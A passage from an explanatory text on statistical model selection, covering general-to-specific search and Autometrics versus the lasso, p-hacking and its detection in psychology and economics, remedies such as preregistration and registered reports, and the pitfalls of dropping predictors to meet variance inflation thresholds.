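| Money supply, very weak effect of government purchases | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Five predictors, some of them very weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With tests at the 1% level, the algorithm found the exact model 71% to 82% of the time in nine of the eleven designs (nine models and two variants). That is impressive with a trillion possible models. The first row is the closest to Freedman's experiment. Forty independent tests at the 1% level would all be insignificant in 67% of null data sets, and the algorithm kept no variables in 79%. At the 10% level it nearly always kept at least one.

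The two failures came from weak signals. The algorithm almost never recovered the full model when government purchases had a coefficient of −0.023, but it succeeded 71% of the time when the coefficient was about fourteen times as large. An effect as small as −0.023 is hard to detect in 139 quarters of data, so the limits of the data mostly explain the failures.

Another test came from a programming mistake that Becker and colleagues found in the original script. The script generated the wrong kind of persistence in the errors, so in five designs the general model did not contain the process that had produced the data. In one of these designs, the algorithm recovered the intended model 1.2% of the time with the original script and 77% after the correction. In another, the rate rose from 24% to 76%, while in the remaining three it barely changed. A flawed general model therefore does not always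 lower the recovery rate, but an analyst who doesn't know the true process can't tell whether the flaw has affected the result.

### Gauge, potency and the newer programs

Exact recovery is a harsh standard, since a model that contains every true predictor and one harmless extra variable counts as a failure. Econometricians now more often use gauge, the average share of irrelevant candidates that the search keeps, and potency, the average share of relevant candidates that it keeps. A perfect search would have a gauge of 0 and a potency of 1.

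If the gauge equals the significance level, a search over 40 irrelevant candidates keeps an average of 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 of them at the 1% level and two at the 5% level. The stricter level also removes more of the relevant variables, as a calculation for uncorrelated predictors in a large sample shows. In that calculation, a predictor's "true t" is its true coefficient divided by the standard error.

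| Significance level | Irrelevant variables kept, of 40 | Potency if true t = 2 | If true t = 3 | If true t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 52% | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 28% | 66% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 10% | 39% | 76% |

The significance level has to be lower when there are more candidate variables. With 1,000 irrelevant candidates, a 5% level would leave 50 of them in the model on average, and a 0.1% level would leave one. The t-statistic required to keep a variable rises only from 1.96 to 3.29, so variables with strong effects are usually kept at the stricter level, though many with moderate effects are dropped. Freedman's screen used a much looser level of 25%.

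A low gauge does not remove the exaggeration that Lukacs and colleagues found in retained coefficients. If a variable's true coefficient is 2 standard errors, the estimates that are significant at the 5% level average about 2.8 standard errors. Hendry and his colleagues therefore apply a correction that shrinks the retained estimates.

Hendry and Hans-Martin Krolzig built a refined version of the algorithm into a commercial program, PcGets. *Improving on 'Data mining reconsidered' by K.D. Hoover and S.J. Perez* (Hendry and Krolzig, 1999) reports that three additions help remove spuriously significant variables: F-tests that discard irrelevant variables before the paths begin, checks on subsamples, and encompassing tests of whether one surviving model can account for the results of its rivals. Jurgen Doornik's Autometrics (2009) replaced the separate paths with a tree search. It can also process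 candidate variables in blocks, so it can start with more candidates than observations.

In a 2003 study that Hoover summarises, Hoover and Perez also compared a later version of their algorithm with Leamer's approach. They simulated growth rates for 107 countries from a pool of 36 variables, with tests at the 5% level. When the true model had seven predictors, general-to-specific search had a gauge of about 4%. It found the true predictors at 93% of the rate achievable by someone who already knew the model and only had to estimate it. A version of extreme-bounds analysis that rejects any variable whose confidence interval includes zero in even one regression had a gauge near zero, but found true predictors at only 13% of that rate. A looser version had a gauge of about 29%. The comparison favours general-to-specific search, because Leamer wanted to expose fragile results, not to recover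 a true model. But it does show that requiring robustness in every specification would discard most of the real effects.

### When a test becomes a design criterion

The critics' main objection concerns the diagnostics in the finished model. Faust and Whiteman (1997), in *General-to-Specific Procedures*, observe that the LSE approach relies almost exclusively on a battery of tests to choose the final specification. Hendry's own three golden rules of econometrics were "test, test, and test".

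Faust and Whiteman's example is a 1992 equation for the demand for money in the United States, by Baba, Hendry and Starr. It includes a nine-quarter moving average of bond yield volatility, and a variable for credit controls that equals −1 in the second quarter of 1980, +1 in the third and 0 otherwise. The equation passes all eleven tests that Baba and colleagues report, and Faust and Whiteman do not find this surprising.

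Suppose an analyst plans one model and tests its residuals for autocorrelation at the 1% level. A sound model fails 1% of the time and a badly autocorrelated one fails often, so a pass is evidence of soundness. Now suppose a program discards every model that fails and reports one that passes. The reported model always passes, whether or not it is sound. The test has become a design criterion, a requirement the model is built to meet, so a pass is no longer independent evidence of soundness. Hoover and Perez (2001), in *Three attitudes towards data mining*, define data mining as a search meant to make the final presentation "meet certain design criteria". Spanos (2000) calls the problem a double use of data, meaning that the same observations are used to form a claim and then to support it, although he defends diagnostic testing as legitimate.

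Hendry's answer is that the analyst tests the general model before deleting anything, so those tests have their normal error rates and a pass is real evidence. The tests along the paths only check that a deletion has not broken something that worked before. This is a good answer if the analyst fixes the general model in advance. If the model fails and the analyst keeps revising it until it passes, the first tests become design criteria too.

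Hoover adds that econometricians use tests first to shape a model and then to evaluate hypotheses within it. He compares the first use to solving a crossword. The solver uses the grid and the clues to find the answers, yet the completed crossword is still convincing because it is very hard to make a wrong set of answers fit. He also cites Halbert White's theorem that the probability of selecting the correct specification approaches one as the sample grows without limit, provided the analyst applies a battery of tests to a fixed set of specifications and the significance levels shrink as the sample grows.

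The strength of the crossword comparison depends on how easily a wrong model can pass the tests. Residual tests catch missing dynamics well, as in Johansen's example, but offer little protection against irrelevant predictors. Raftery's regressions on random numbers passed the usual residual checks. In Hoover and Perez's experiment, the protection against noise seems to come mainly from the strict significance level, since loosening it from 1% to 10% cut the success rate on pure noise from 79% to 7%. Hansen (1999), in *Discussion of ‘Data Mining Reconsidered’*, supports this view with numerical evidence that simple information criteria, a family that includes AIC, work at least as well as the complicated algorithm.

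The simulations are a better defence than the theorem. Gauge and potency compare the selected variables with a known truth, so a search can't improve them just by making its own diagnostics pass. However, they measure the procedure, and an economist with one real data set still needs evidence about the particular model it selects. In simulations similar to Lovell's and to Hoover and Perez's, Clark (2000) finds that comparing forecasts on data outside the estimation sample can help prevent overfitting after a general-to-specific search. The 1999 algorithm leaves no data for this comparison, because its final stage uses all the observations.

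### What the simulations take for granted

In almost all these experiments, the general model contains the true one. Becker and colleagues make the same assumption for simplicity, but admit that it is questionable in econometrics because relevant variables may be missing. A search that can delete irrelevant variables still can't add one that nobody measured. If the missing variable is correlated with one in the pool, the search may keep that one as a substitute, with a small p-value.

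Even the correct set of predictors may not answer the economist's question. Hoover gives the example of electricity, whose price and quantity both depend on supply and demand. To learn how price affects demand, an economist needs a variable that shifts supply, such as the price of coal, and must know that it does not directly affect demand. The price and quantity data cannot establish this second condition. Faust and Whiteman consider the LSE approach a pragmatic way to fit short, autocorrelated series, but they object to treating an equation as a description of economic structure merely because it has passed enough tests. In Campbell's terms, the tests support statistical conclusion validity but do not establish internal validity.

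Hendry has since described the criticisms as "all now rebutted" in the abstract of *A Brief History of General‐to‐specific Modelling*. That is fair for the claim that all automated search must produce nonsense, but not for the objection about structure. Pagan and Veall, in *Data mining and the econometrics industry*, took the more cautious position that general-to-specific search can be valuable but that it was premature to eliminate other strategies.

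### Autometrics against the lasso

The main alternative today is the lasso, which chooses coefficients to minimise the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets many to exactly zero, which removes those variables. The analyst must choose λ, often by cross-validation. In *GAM(L)A* (2022), the lasso with a light penalty had a potency of 98% but a gauge of 25%. A heavier penalty brought the gauge close to zero but reduced the potency to 59%. Autometrics combined high potency with a gauge near the level the analyst had set.

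Economists usually care less about the list of variables than about one coefficient, such as the effect of a policy. A search can easily damage that coefficient by deleting a control that has a weak relation to the outcome but a strong one to the policy, which creates omitted-variable bias. The double lasso therefore selects twice, once for variables that predict the outcome and once for variables that predict the policy, and then runs an ordinary regression with every control that either step selected. Hué, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation in high-dimensional linear regression*, do the same with Autometrics. They simulated 400 observations with 210 uncorrelated controls, ten of them relevant, and a policy whose true effect was zero:

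| Method | Average estimate (truth is 0) | Root mean squared error | Potency | Gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 210 controls | 0.001 | 0.075 | 100% | 100% |
| Autometrics once, 5% level | 0.083 | 0.114 | 43% | 4% |
| Double lasso, lighter penalty | 0.001 | 0.060 | 100% | 22% |
| Double lasso, heavier penalty | 0.034 | 0.070 | 77% | 2% |
| Double adaptive lasso, heavier penalty | 0.007 | 0.056 | 95% | 9% |
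| Double Autometrics, 5% level | 0.010 | 0.056 | 91% | 8% |

Using Autometrics once kept the gauge below its target but gave a worse estimate than no selection, because it dropped more than half of the controls that mattered. Selecting twice, with double Autometrics, fixed most of this. In this easy setting, it performed about as well as the adaptive lasso, a lasso variant that penalises coefficients more heavily when their initial estimates are small. When the controls had strong negative correlations, the lasso methods became biased but double Autometrics did not.

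Hué and colleagues then tested the hypothesis that poor countries grow faster than rich ones once other differences are taken into account, using 90 observations and 60 controls. The hypothesis implies a negative coefficient on initial income. The double lasso gave a negative coefficient, significant at the 10% level, under three of four common penalties. Double Autometrics gave negative estimates that were closer to zero and not significant at either setting, and Hué and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis fails. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, since the 90% interval from double Autometrics at the 5% setting runs from −0.057 to 0.005 and includes all four double-lasso estimates.

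With plain Autometrics, used once, the estimated effect was a significant −0.043 at the 1% setting and an insignificant −0.005 at the 5% setting. The choice of setting is therefore part of the specification. An economist who runs the program at both settings and reports the preferred answer is conducting a second search, which the program's error rates do not cover.

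## P-hacking in psychology and economics

Most scientists choose their specifications by hand, without a written rule or a record of what they tried. If they keep trying specifications, deliberately or not, until a p-value falls below the threshold, they are p-hacking. The behavioural scientists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who coined the term, showed in 2011 how easy this is.

### Four ordinary choices

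Researchers running an experiment must make many decisions that no theory settles. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reviewed about 30 psychology articles to see how researchers handle outliers in reaction times. Some discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds and others discarded those faster than 300, while the upper cutoff ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is clearly wrong, so a researcher who tries several can sincerely defend the one that gives the lowest p-value.

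Simmons and colleagues measured the effect of such freedom by simulating null experiments, starting from a design with 20 observations in each of two conditions. For each row below, they simulated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positive rate at p < 0.05 | At p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Test two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
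| B. Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| C. Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| D. Run three conditions, then drop one or keep all | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| A and B | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Four independent tests with the error rates in the first four rows would produce at least one false positive about 36% of the time. The combined rate is much higher because the choices multiply. A researcher can test each of three outcomes at two sample sizes, with three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing the conditions, which makes 72 analyses. Because these analyses overlap heavily, they produce at least one false positive about as often as 18 independent tests would.

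Checking the results during data collection and stopping once the p-value falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate. About 70% of behavioural scientists in one survey admitted checking during data collection, and many of the researchers Simmons and colleagues talked to thought it harmless. If a researcher starts with 10 observations per condition, runs a test after each additional one, and gives up at 50, the false positive rate is 22%. Testing only after every 20 additional observations still gives 13%. The p-value of a null experiment rises and falls as data arrive, so each extra test is another chance to find it below 0.05. If the sample could grow forever, the p-value would be certain to fall below 0.05 at some point.

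Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment. Their first write-up described 20 University of Pennsylvania students who listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental that came with Windows 7, and then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles listeners were 20.1 years old on average and the others 21.5 (p = 0.040). The researchers had assigned the songs at random and everything they reported was true, but the implied effect is impossible, since a song cannot change a person's age.

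The full account included 34 students, some of whom had listened to a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles. The researchers checked the results after about every ten students and had not planned when to stop. They also asked ten other questions, including how old the students felt and which Canadian quarterback had won an award. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

The 61% in the table is how often a researcher who uses all four freedoms would reject a true null hypothesis in the simulations. The share of significant findings that are false also depends on how many of the tested effects are real. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many articles have cited the 2011 paper to suggest that psychology has a high rate of false findings, but the 61% alone doesn't establish this. Nobody knows how many researchers p-hack this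 hard. If all of them did and detected every real effect, 38% of significant findings would be false when half of the tested effects are real, and 85% when one in ten is.

### One analysis, chosen after seeing the data

Researchers accused of p-hacking often reply that they ran only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) believe them but argue that running only one analysis does not rule out the problem. They write T(y; φ) for a test statistic computed from data y with analysis choices φ. A preregistered test fixes φ in advance. Fishing means computing T for many values of φ and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken think most researchers compute T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data, so other data would have led to a different test.

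Suppose a researcher tests a useless memory drug, plots the results, and sees a wider gap between drug and placebo among the women than among the men. The researcher then runs a significance test on the women only. This produces one p-value and leaves no discarded analysis to disclose. But with equally large groups, the false positive rate is almost 10%, the same as if the researcher had tested both sexes and reported the lower p-value, because the sex with the wider gap is also the one with the lower p-value.

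One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of whether men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, affects their views on redistributing wealth. Its main result was an interaction between strength and socioeconomic status. In the American sample, the interaction was not significant until the researchers removed two questionnaire items that correlated poorly with the rest. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may make perfect sense, but the researchers made it after seeing the data. If the first result had been significant, they might have had no reason to look at the items.

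The forking paths argument depends on what researchers would have done with different data, which nobody can check. Gelman and Loken answer that a p-value also depends on data that did not occur, so anyone who uses one has to accept questions about how other data would have been analyzed. They add that forking paths do little harm when effects and samples are large and measurement is precise, but they think this is rarely true of the studies they discuss.

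### Bunching near the threshold

If researchers search until p < 0.05 and then stop, published p-values might pile up just below 0.05. Masicampo and Lalande (2012), in *A peculiar prevalence of p values just below .05*, collected 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from 12 issues of each of three psychology journals. Lower values were more common, and an exponential curve fitted most of the distribution well. But between 0.045 and 0.050 the count was 99 above the curve, while counts in the other intervals of that width differed from it by an average of 19. An assistant who did not know the study's purpose recounted one of the journals and found the same pattern.

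In *What p-hacking really looks like*, a comment on the study, the psychologist Daniël Lakens (2014) objects to fitting a single smooth curve to the p-values. Journals publish fewer results above 0.05, so the distribution should drop sharply there, and one smooth curve cannot fit both sides of the drop. Publication bias alone would therefore produce a poor fit just below 0.05. Lakens adds that p-hacking raises the number of false positives across the whole range from 0 to 0.05, which is much harder to see than a bump.

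In *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in psychology*, Hartgerink, van Aert and colleagues (2016) used a program to extract 258,050 test results from eight journals, and compared significant results only with each other. Exactly reported p-values had a bump just below 0.05 in three of the journals, but it disappeared when they recalculated the p-values from the test statistics. They also found incorrectly rounded p-values in all the psychology journals. Rounding down to 0.05 is another way to meet the threshold, and it doesn't require searching through different analyses.

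Psychologists could still have been p-hacking even though the bump was missing. In simulations by Hartgerink and colleagues, repeatedly checking results during data collection created a bump when the true effect was zero or small. When the effect was moderate, the same practice produced extra significant results but no bump.

Economists usually look at the z-statistic, a coefficient divided by its standard error, which is significant at the 5% level beyond ±1.96. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, examined over 21,000 tests from 25 leading journals and found that the problem depends on the research method:

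- Randomised trials and regression discontinuity designs, which compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, showed the fewest signs of it.
- Difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in affected and unaffected groups, showed more.
- Instrumental-variable studies, which need a variable like Hoover's price of coal that shifts the cause without directly affecting the outcome, showed the most.

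The five most prestigious journals did no better than the rest, and there was no sign of improvement over time.

Rounding complicates these results too. If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.020 and a standard error of 0.010, the calculated z-statistic is 2.00, just above the 5% significance threshold of 1.96. But the unrounded value could be between 1.86 and 2.16, which corresponds to p-values between 0.063 and 0.031. Because papers often report few digits, many calculated z-statistics equal exactly 2. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on *Methods Matter*, corrected for this, and the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies. It remained for instrumental variables, and the results at the 1% and 10% thresholds changed little.

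Published test statistics could bunch at significance thresholds because of authors or because of journals. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) examined over 20,000 test statistics from 705 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal. The first drafts already had humps at the 5% and 10% thresholds. Editors were more likely to reject papers without review if their results were marginally significant, while referees tended to recommend those papers. These tendencies roughly cancelled out, so the full review process barely changed the distribution.

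The authors therefore seem to be the main source of the hump, although some may have already revised their papers for other journals. In the study's survey of applied microeconomists, about half said they had at least once left some outcomes or analyses out of a final draft. A quarter had chosen regressors after looking at the results, and 18% had excluded or recategorised data after seeing what difference it made. About 30% had dropped a study or held back a paper in the previous five years because the result was null. Shelving null results can also produce a hump. Large z-statistics are rarer than small ones, so removing many below 1.96 leaves a peak just above it.

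### What formal tests can detect

Statistical tests for p-hacking compare reported p-values with the distribution expected without p-hacking. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, explain that under general conditions this curve should decline without jumps as p-values increase, and stay below certain upper limits. A researcher who tries a second specification only if the first is not significant creates a jump at 0.05, which a test can detect. A researcher who runs every specification and reports the smallest p-value shifts the whole curve towards zero. Larger true effects would shift it in much the same way, and only tests based on the upper limits might detect this kind of p-hacking.

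Elliott and colleagues also warn that, without further assumptions, no test can distinguish p-hacking from publication bias. They do not consider the popular caliper test, which compares the number of results just above and just below the significance threshold, because some distributions of true effects produce a hump near the threshold even without p-hacking.

Some p-hacking leaves no trace in the published statistics, as Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves. An honest t-statistic is a true effect plus noise, much like Manheim and Garrabrant's M = G + noise. Let the true effects follow a standard normal distribution, and let each researcher run two independent tests of the same effect and report the larger. The reported statistic is then

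t = Z₁ + max(Z₂, Z₃),

where Z₁ is the true effect, the maximum is the selected noise, and all three Zs are independent standard normal draws. Now imagine an honest literature in which max(Z₂, Z₃) is the true effect and Z₁ the noise. Its t-statistics have exactly the same distribution. In the p-hacked literature they are too high by an average of 0.56, and in the honest one they are correct on average, but no analysis of the t-statistics alone can tell which is which.

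Faridani's test measures the distance between the observed distribution and the nearest one that could arise without p-hacking, so with enough data it can find any detectable distortion. In 19,155 t-statistics from economics articles, it found distortions in all four research methods, including randomised trials, regardless of how Faridani handled rounding. None of seven older tests did this. It found no distortions in 17,680 test results from large medical trials, which is encouraging but does not rule out undetectable ones.

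These tests also fail when samples are huge. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) points out that studies of commercial learning platforms, with millions of observations, have almost unlimited statistical power. Researchers therefore don't need to push p-values below 0.05, and the distribution of p-values carries no information about selective reporting.

### One data set, many teams

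Several projects have given many teams the same data and reported all their results, to measure how much findings vary with analysts' choices when significance is not rewarded. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams tested whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, and their prior beliefs did not explain the differences in their results.

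In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau et al., 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About 25% of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The red-card teams, by contrast, disagreed mainly about the size of an effect rather than its direction.

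Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and attributed the variation in the teams' results to an ambiguous question. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to darker-skinned players?" could be about a raw difference or about discrimination between otherwise similar players, and the teams chose covariates to suit their own reading. With a precise question, Auspurg and Brüderl found that the results varied only within a narrow range. This is a fair criticism of the project as a measure of uncertainty, but it is less reassuring about p-hacking, because published papers often ask equally vague questions and their authors can settle on a reading after seeing the results.

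*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the largest reanalysis project so far, covers 100 published studies, with at least five independent reanalyses of one claim from each. It reports that 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. A reanalysis can fall outside that tolerance and still support the original claim. But the variation in results means that an author who wanted a somewhat larger estimate could often have found a defensible analysis that gave one.

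### Careers and journals

Campbell expected people to corrupt any indicator that decides their rewards, and p-values help decide scientists' rewards. Significant results are easier to publish, and publications bring jobs, promotions and salary. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues describe a project in which researchers followed 221 survey-experiment proposals that had won a competitive award. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up at all, so much of the selection happened before any journal saw a paper.

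Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that rewards for publication can make research methods worse even if nobody responds to them consciously. In their model, laboratories differ in how much effort they put into each study. Less effort lets a laboratory run more studies but produces more false positives. The laboratories that publish most are the most likely to found new ones, which inherit their methods. Over many generations, effort falls and false positives become more common, although no one in the model cheats or changes strategy. Replication studies, with penalties for results that fail to replicate, slow the decline but do not stop it.

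The result depends on what laboratories in the model can do. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2021) let them also invest effort in theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful laboratories can then survive, and false positives can stay low even without replication. Both papers describe possible mechanisms, but neither shows how real laboratories have changed. The evidence from the *Journal of Human Resources* supports the incentive argument only in part, because the journal's referees favoured significance but its editors screened out many marginal results.

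*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) presents a model in which p-hacking can make published estimates more accurate. The paper distinguishes slow p-hacking, which nudges a result through small changes in the analysis, from fast p-hacking, which draws new data until they give the desired result. If the true effect is 1 standard error and a journal publishes only estimates above 1.96, the published estimates average 2.49. If researchers nudge every estimate between 1.5 and 1.96 up to the threshold, more modest estimates are published and the average falls to 2.25. But when the true effect is zero, the same nudging raises the false positive rate from 2.5% to 6.7%.

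Slow p-hacking reduces the bias only when journals select strongly, but fast p-hacking always increases it. Applying their model to published studies, Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have reduced the bias by up to 54% in research on behavioural nudges and increased it by 27% in research on foreign aid and growth. They do not recommend p-hacking, and their figures depend on assumptions about the distribution of true effects and concern only average estimates.

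### Disclosure and advance plans

Simmons and colleagues wanted authors to disclose their choices. Under their rules, authors would decide in advance when to stop collecting data, collect at least 20 observations per condition, list every variable and condition, and report the results with and without any exclusions and covariates. Disclosure would have exposed the Beatles experiment, but it cannot reveal unreported studies. Authors can also misuse the advice. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) describe a paper that cited them as a reason for "purposefully avoiding an unnecessarily large sample", although a larger sample planned in advance does not raise the false positive rate.

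Preregistration means publicly recording a study's hypotheses, and ideally its full analysis, before seeing the data. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024), by Brodeur and co-authors, compared randomised trials in economics and found that registration alone made no clear difference, but that trials with a detailed analysis plan showed less p-hacking.

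Even a detailed plan works only if someone compares it with the paper. Claesen and colleagues (2021) did this for 27 preregistered psychology studies in *Comparing dream to reality*. Only two followed their plans completely, and only one of the others disclosed every deviation. Researchers can also p-hack while following a plan exactly. In Cai and colleagues' leading example of fast p-hacking, a researcher preregisters an experiment, discards an insignificant result, and runs the whole experiment again. Each attempt is a valid test at the 5% level, but if there is no real effect, five attempts give a 23% chance of a publishable result.

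Registered reports remove the reward for p-hacking because the journal reviews the question and methods before the results exist and promises to publish regardless of the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is hard to explain by researchers' skill in choosing hypotheses alone, because even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need an average power of 96%.

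The comparison was not randomised, and the choice of topic probably explains some of the gap. Many registered reports are replications, and researchers may choose the format for claims they doubt. Still, this is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, and registered reports are the remedy that stops journals from using the p-value as a condition for publication.

### Specification curves and stricter critical values

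Many studies use existing data, so researchers often cannot plan the analysis before seeing the data. For these studies, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) propose in *Specification curve analysis* to run every reasonable specification and plot the estimates in order of size. Because the specifications share data, counting the significant ones is not a valid test. The analyst instead builds many artificial data sets in which the effect is absent, for instance by shuffling the predictor, and runs every specification on each. The analyst then checks how often these data sets produce a curve as extreme as the real one.

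A specification curve makes it difficult to hide an inconvenient specification, but someone still has to decide which specifications are reasonable. An author can fill the curve with minor variations on a favoured model. If these variations all leave out the same important variable, they will all have omitted-variable bias, and their agreement will be little evidence for the result. The curve also doesn't show experiments that the author discarded.

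McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, accept that researchers will p-hack and raise the bar to compensate. In their model, a researcher collects one independent sample after another and stops at the first significant result or at a random deadline. Let s be the chance that a single null test is significant, and γ the chance of finishing each further sample in time. The expected number of tests is

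1/(1 − γ(1 − s)),

and the overall false positive rate is s times that number. McCloskey and Michaillat estimate from data on the fate of real studies that s should be about one fifth of the desired level. For a two-sided test at 5%, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.57.

A fifth corresponds to a γ of about 0.81. With the usual threshold, researchers in this model would run 4.3 tests on average and have a false positive rate of 22%. A simple Bonferroni correction for 4.3 tests would fall slightly short, leaving a rate of 5.8%, because researchers would respond to the stricter threshold by running more tests (5.0 on average). Most of the increase in the critical value therefore comes from correcting for the number of tests, and the further correction for strategic behaviour is quite small.

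The weak point is the assumed number of tests. Five may be realistic when each test needs a new sample, but not when each takes a few seconds on data already in hand. The abstract of the published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2024), describes the calibration as one for medical science. A critical value of 2.57 is almost the same as requiring p < 0.01, and in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, a researcher with all four freedoms still got a false positive 21.5% of the time at that level. The stricter standard would also make it harder for honest researchers to detect real effects. A planned study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the old threshold would have a 59% chance at the new one.

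## Deleting variables to meet a variance inflation threshold

Deleting predictors until every variance inflation factor (VIF) falls below 10 is harmful because it changes what the remaining coefficients measure. This differs from p-hacking, which exploits noise in the outcome, because the formula for the VIF uses only the predictors.

Teachers and researchers both recommend deleting variables when the variance inflation factor (VIF) is too high. SSCC's *No Multicollinearity*, a teaching page from the University of Wisconsin, says the VIF should be below a cut-off such as 5 or 10 and lists dropping variables among the remedies. *Habitual lifestyle timing explains circadian timing, but daily lifestyle changes do not* (2026), a study of body clocks, states that a VIF above 10 "warrants removal of a predictor from a model".

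### A correct model that fails and a false one that passes

Imagine a larger potato farm with 200 plots, where we know the truth. Water (x₁) has no effect on yield, and each unit of fertiliser (x₂) adds one tonne. Both predictors have a variance of 1, as does the error, and the correlation between them is 0.95. These are the results to expect from three regressions, with standard errors in brackets:

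| Predictors | VIF | Water coefficient | Fertiliser coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and fertiliser | 10.3 | 0 (0.23) | 1 (0.23) | 0.50 |
| Water only | 1 | 0.95 (0.07) | | 0.45 |
| Fertiliser only | 1 | | 1 (0.07) | 0.50 |

The first model is correct. It estimates the effect of fertiliser with a t-statistic of about 4.4, and its coefficient on water is significant only 5% of the time, as it should be. But it fails the rule of 10. If the farmer deletes fertiliser, the VIF drops to 1 and water gets a coefficient of 0.95 with a t-statistic of about 13, even though water has no effect. If the variables are normally distributed, the usual residual tests would not detect the error.

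The false coefficient is omitted-variable bias. If β₁ and β₂ are the true effects, a regression without x₂ gives x₁ an expected coefficient of

β₁ + β₂δ,

where δ is the slope from a regression of x₂ on x₁. Here that is 0 + 1 × 0.95. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so more data will not reduce the bias. With 20,000 plots, the standard errors in the full model would shrink to 0.023, while the model with only water would still give 0.95, now with a t-statistic of about 128.

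With two predictors, both VIFs equal 1/(1 − r²), where r is their correlation, so they give no reason to delete one rather than the other. A program that removes the predictor with the highest VIF has to break the tie using something irrelevant, such as column order. The farmer would do better to keep whichever predictor gives the higher R², which is the wrong one only about 1% of the time.

That safeguard is weaker when the effect is smaller. If a unit of fertiliser adds only 0.3 tonnes, the wrong predictor, water, is kept about 25% of the time and then has a t-statistic of around 4. In the full model, usually neither coefficient would be significant, which is the right conclusion because the data aren't enough to tell which of the two had the effect.

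Deleting a variable sometimes makes the remaining estimates more accurate. With two predictors, removing one lowers the mean squared error of the other's coefficient if the removed variable's true effect is smaller than its standard error in the full model. On this farm, fertiliser would have to add less than 0.23 tonnes, which can't be determined from the VIF alone.

### Why a high VIF can be harmless

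The VIF is one of four quantities that determine the precision of a coefficient:

Var(bⱼ) = σ²/(n × s²ⱼ) × VIFⱼ,

where σ² is the error variance, n the number of observations and s²ⱼ the variance of predictor j. *Linear Model and Extensions* proves the result for fixed predictors without assuming that the true relationship is linear. On the farm it gives 1/200 × 10.26 = 0.051, and the square root is the standard error of 0.23. Without the correlation between water and fertiliser, about 20 plots would have been enough for the same precision.

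A large sample, a small error variance or a widely spread predictor can therefore offset a high VIF. The sociologist Robert O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, illustrates this with three hypothetical studies that estimate the same coefficient:

| Study | VIF | R² of the model | Observations | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.25 | 0.40 | 100 | 3.00 |
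| Comparison 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 397 | 3.67 |
| Comparison 2 | 40 | 0.95 | 1,585 | 7.35 |

In the second comparison, the higher VIF multiplies the variance by 32. The better fit divides it by 12 and the larger sample by 16, so the variance ends up at one sixth of the baseline. A reviewer who applied the rule of 10 would accept the least precise of the three studies and question the other two.

The t-statistic already accounts for the VIF, so anyone who discounts a significant coefficient because of its VIF counts the same problem twice. O'Brien compares this to doubting every study with fewer than 200 observations under a "rule of 200". He also cites the econometrician Arthur Goldberger, who suspected that textbooks discuss multicollinearity much more than small samples because the small-sample problem lacks an impressive name, and suggested calling it "micronumerosity".

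O'Brien argues that the VIF matters when a coefficient is not significant or its confidence interval is too wide to be useful, because collinearity may be the reason. Even then, he warns against automatically deleting a correlated predictor. The model no longer controls for the deleted predictor, which changes what the remaining coefficient means, so the analyst is often testing a different theory.

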